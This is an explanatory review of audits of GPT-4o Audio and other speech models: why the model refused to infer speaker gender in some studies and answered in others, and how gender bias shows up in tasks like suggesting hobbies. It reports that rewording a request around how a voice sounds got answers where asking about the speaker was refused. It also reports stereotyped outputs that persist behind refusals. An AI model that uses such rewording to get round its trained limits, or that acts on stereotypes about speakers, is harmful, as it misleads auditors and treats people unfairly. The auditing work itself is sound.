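### Why GPT-4o Audio refused in one study and answered in another

GPT-4o Audio consistently declined when Holtermann and colleagues asked it to identify a speaker's gender, but in *Voice or Stereotype?* it gave a usable answer for 169 of 180 clips. Two earlier studies also got opposite results. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, got almost nothing but refusals, while Chen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing Health in Home Healthcare*, got answers that were right 86% of the time.

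| Study | Name given for the model | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | gpt-4o-audio-preview, October 2024 version | Identify the speaker's gender | Almost always refused |
| Chen and colleagues | gpt-4o-audio-preview | Describe how the speaker sounds, including "perceived age group, gender" | Answered |
| Holtermann and colleagues | gpt-4o-audio-preview | Infer the speaker's gender | Consistently refused |
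| *Voice or Stereotype?* | gpt-audio | Say whether the speaker "sounds like a man or a woman" | Usually answered |

The wording probably explains much of the difference, since the requests that worked asked about the sound of a voice, while those that failed asked about the speaker. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) makes a similar distinction. The model should refuse to infer gender identity, but for traits that a listener could plausibly hear, such as an accent, OpenAI trained it to give a hedged answer like "they sound like they have a British accent". Asking whether someone sounds like a man resembles the accent question.

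The model doesn't always behave as trained. In OpenAI's tests, the released model responded to such questions as intended 84% of the time. Lin and colleagues also found that it refused one task but accepted another, even though both involved judging whether two clips came from the same person. They suspected that the instructions caused the difference.

The model version could matter too. The name "gpt-audio" in *Voice or Stereotype?* may refer to a later model, and a company can change the model behind a name. Comparing Chen's team with Holtermann's is more informative because both used "gpt-4o-audio-preview", but their recordings and requests both differed. An auditor could separate the effects of version and wording by giving each version the same clips with both wordings.

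Refusals can distort an audit's results. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused 89.5% of questions about recognising speakers and answered the rest correctly. Counting refusals as mistakes would make the model seem almost unable to tell voices apart. Leaving refusals out can also mislead if the model refuses more often for some voices or topics, so an auditor should report refusals separately for each group.

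A model that refuses to name someone's gender may also still be influenced by it. In Holtermann's test, GPT-4o Audio chose stereotypically female jobs in 45.0% of answers about the lowest voices and 51.5% of answers about the highest. An auditor who recorded only the refusals would not have looked for this difference, though it is small and the narrow margins of error discussed earlier make it uncertain.

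### A comparison with recorded human speech

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of actors instead of synthetic voices, and open-ended tasks instead of forced choices. The 91 actors, 48 men and 43 women, all read the same 12 neutral sentences with different emotions. Twelve models then did tasks such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or writing a story. One model, DeSTA, suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men.

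The team scored the difference between women and men from 0 to 100. The average across models was 14.0 for hobbies but only 1.9 for reviews of job candidates. DeSTA had the highest score for hobbies, at 46. With two groups, this means that about 46% of one group's suggestions would have to change to match the other's, while about 54% already overlap. The researchers, however, write that such a score means the two groups' results barely overlap.

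Their significance test has an advantage over Holtermann's because it shuffles the gender labels between whole speakers rather than individual answers, so hundreds of answers about one actor don't count as hundreds of independent people. Even with this stricter test, all 12 models showed significant differences between women and men on at least three of the five tasks.

The low scores for job candidates are harder to interpret. Most models gave nearly everyone a middling assessment and average pay, which produces a small gap whether or not the model would treat women and men equally when it had to choose between them. The actors' labels, which came with the recordings, were also binary, so the test doesn't show how the models respond to nonbinary speakers. Human speech makes the test more realistic, but acted sentences still differ from a person asking a chatbot for help.
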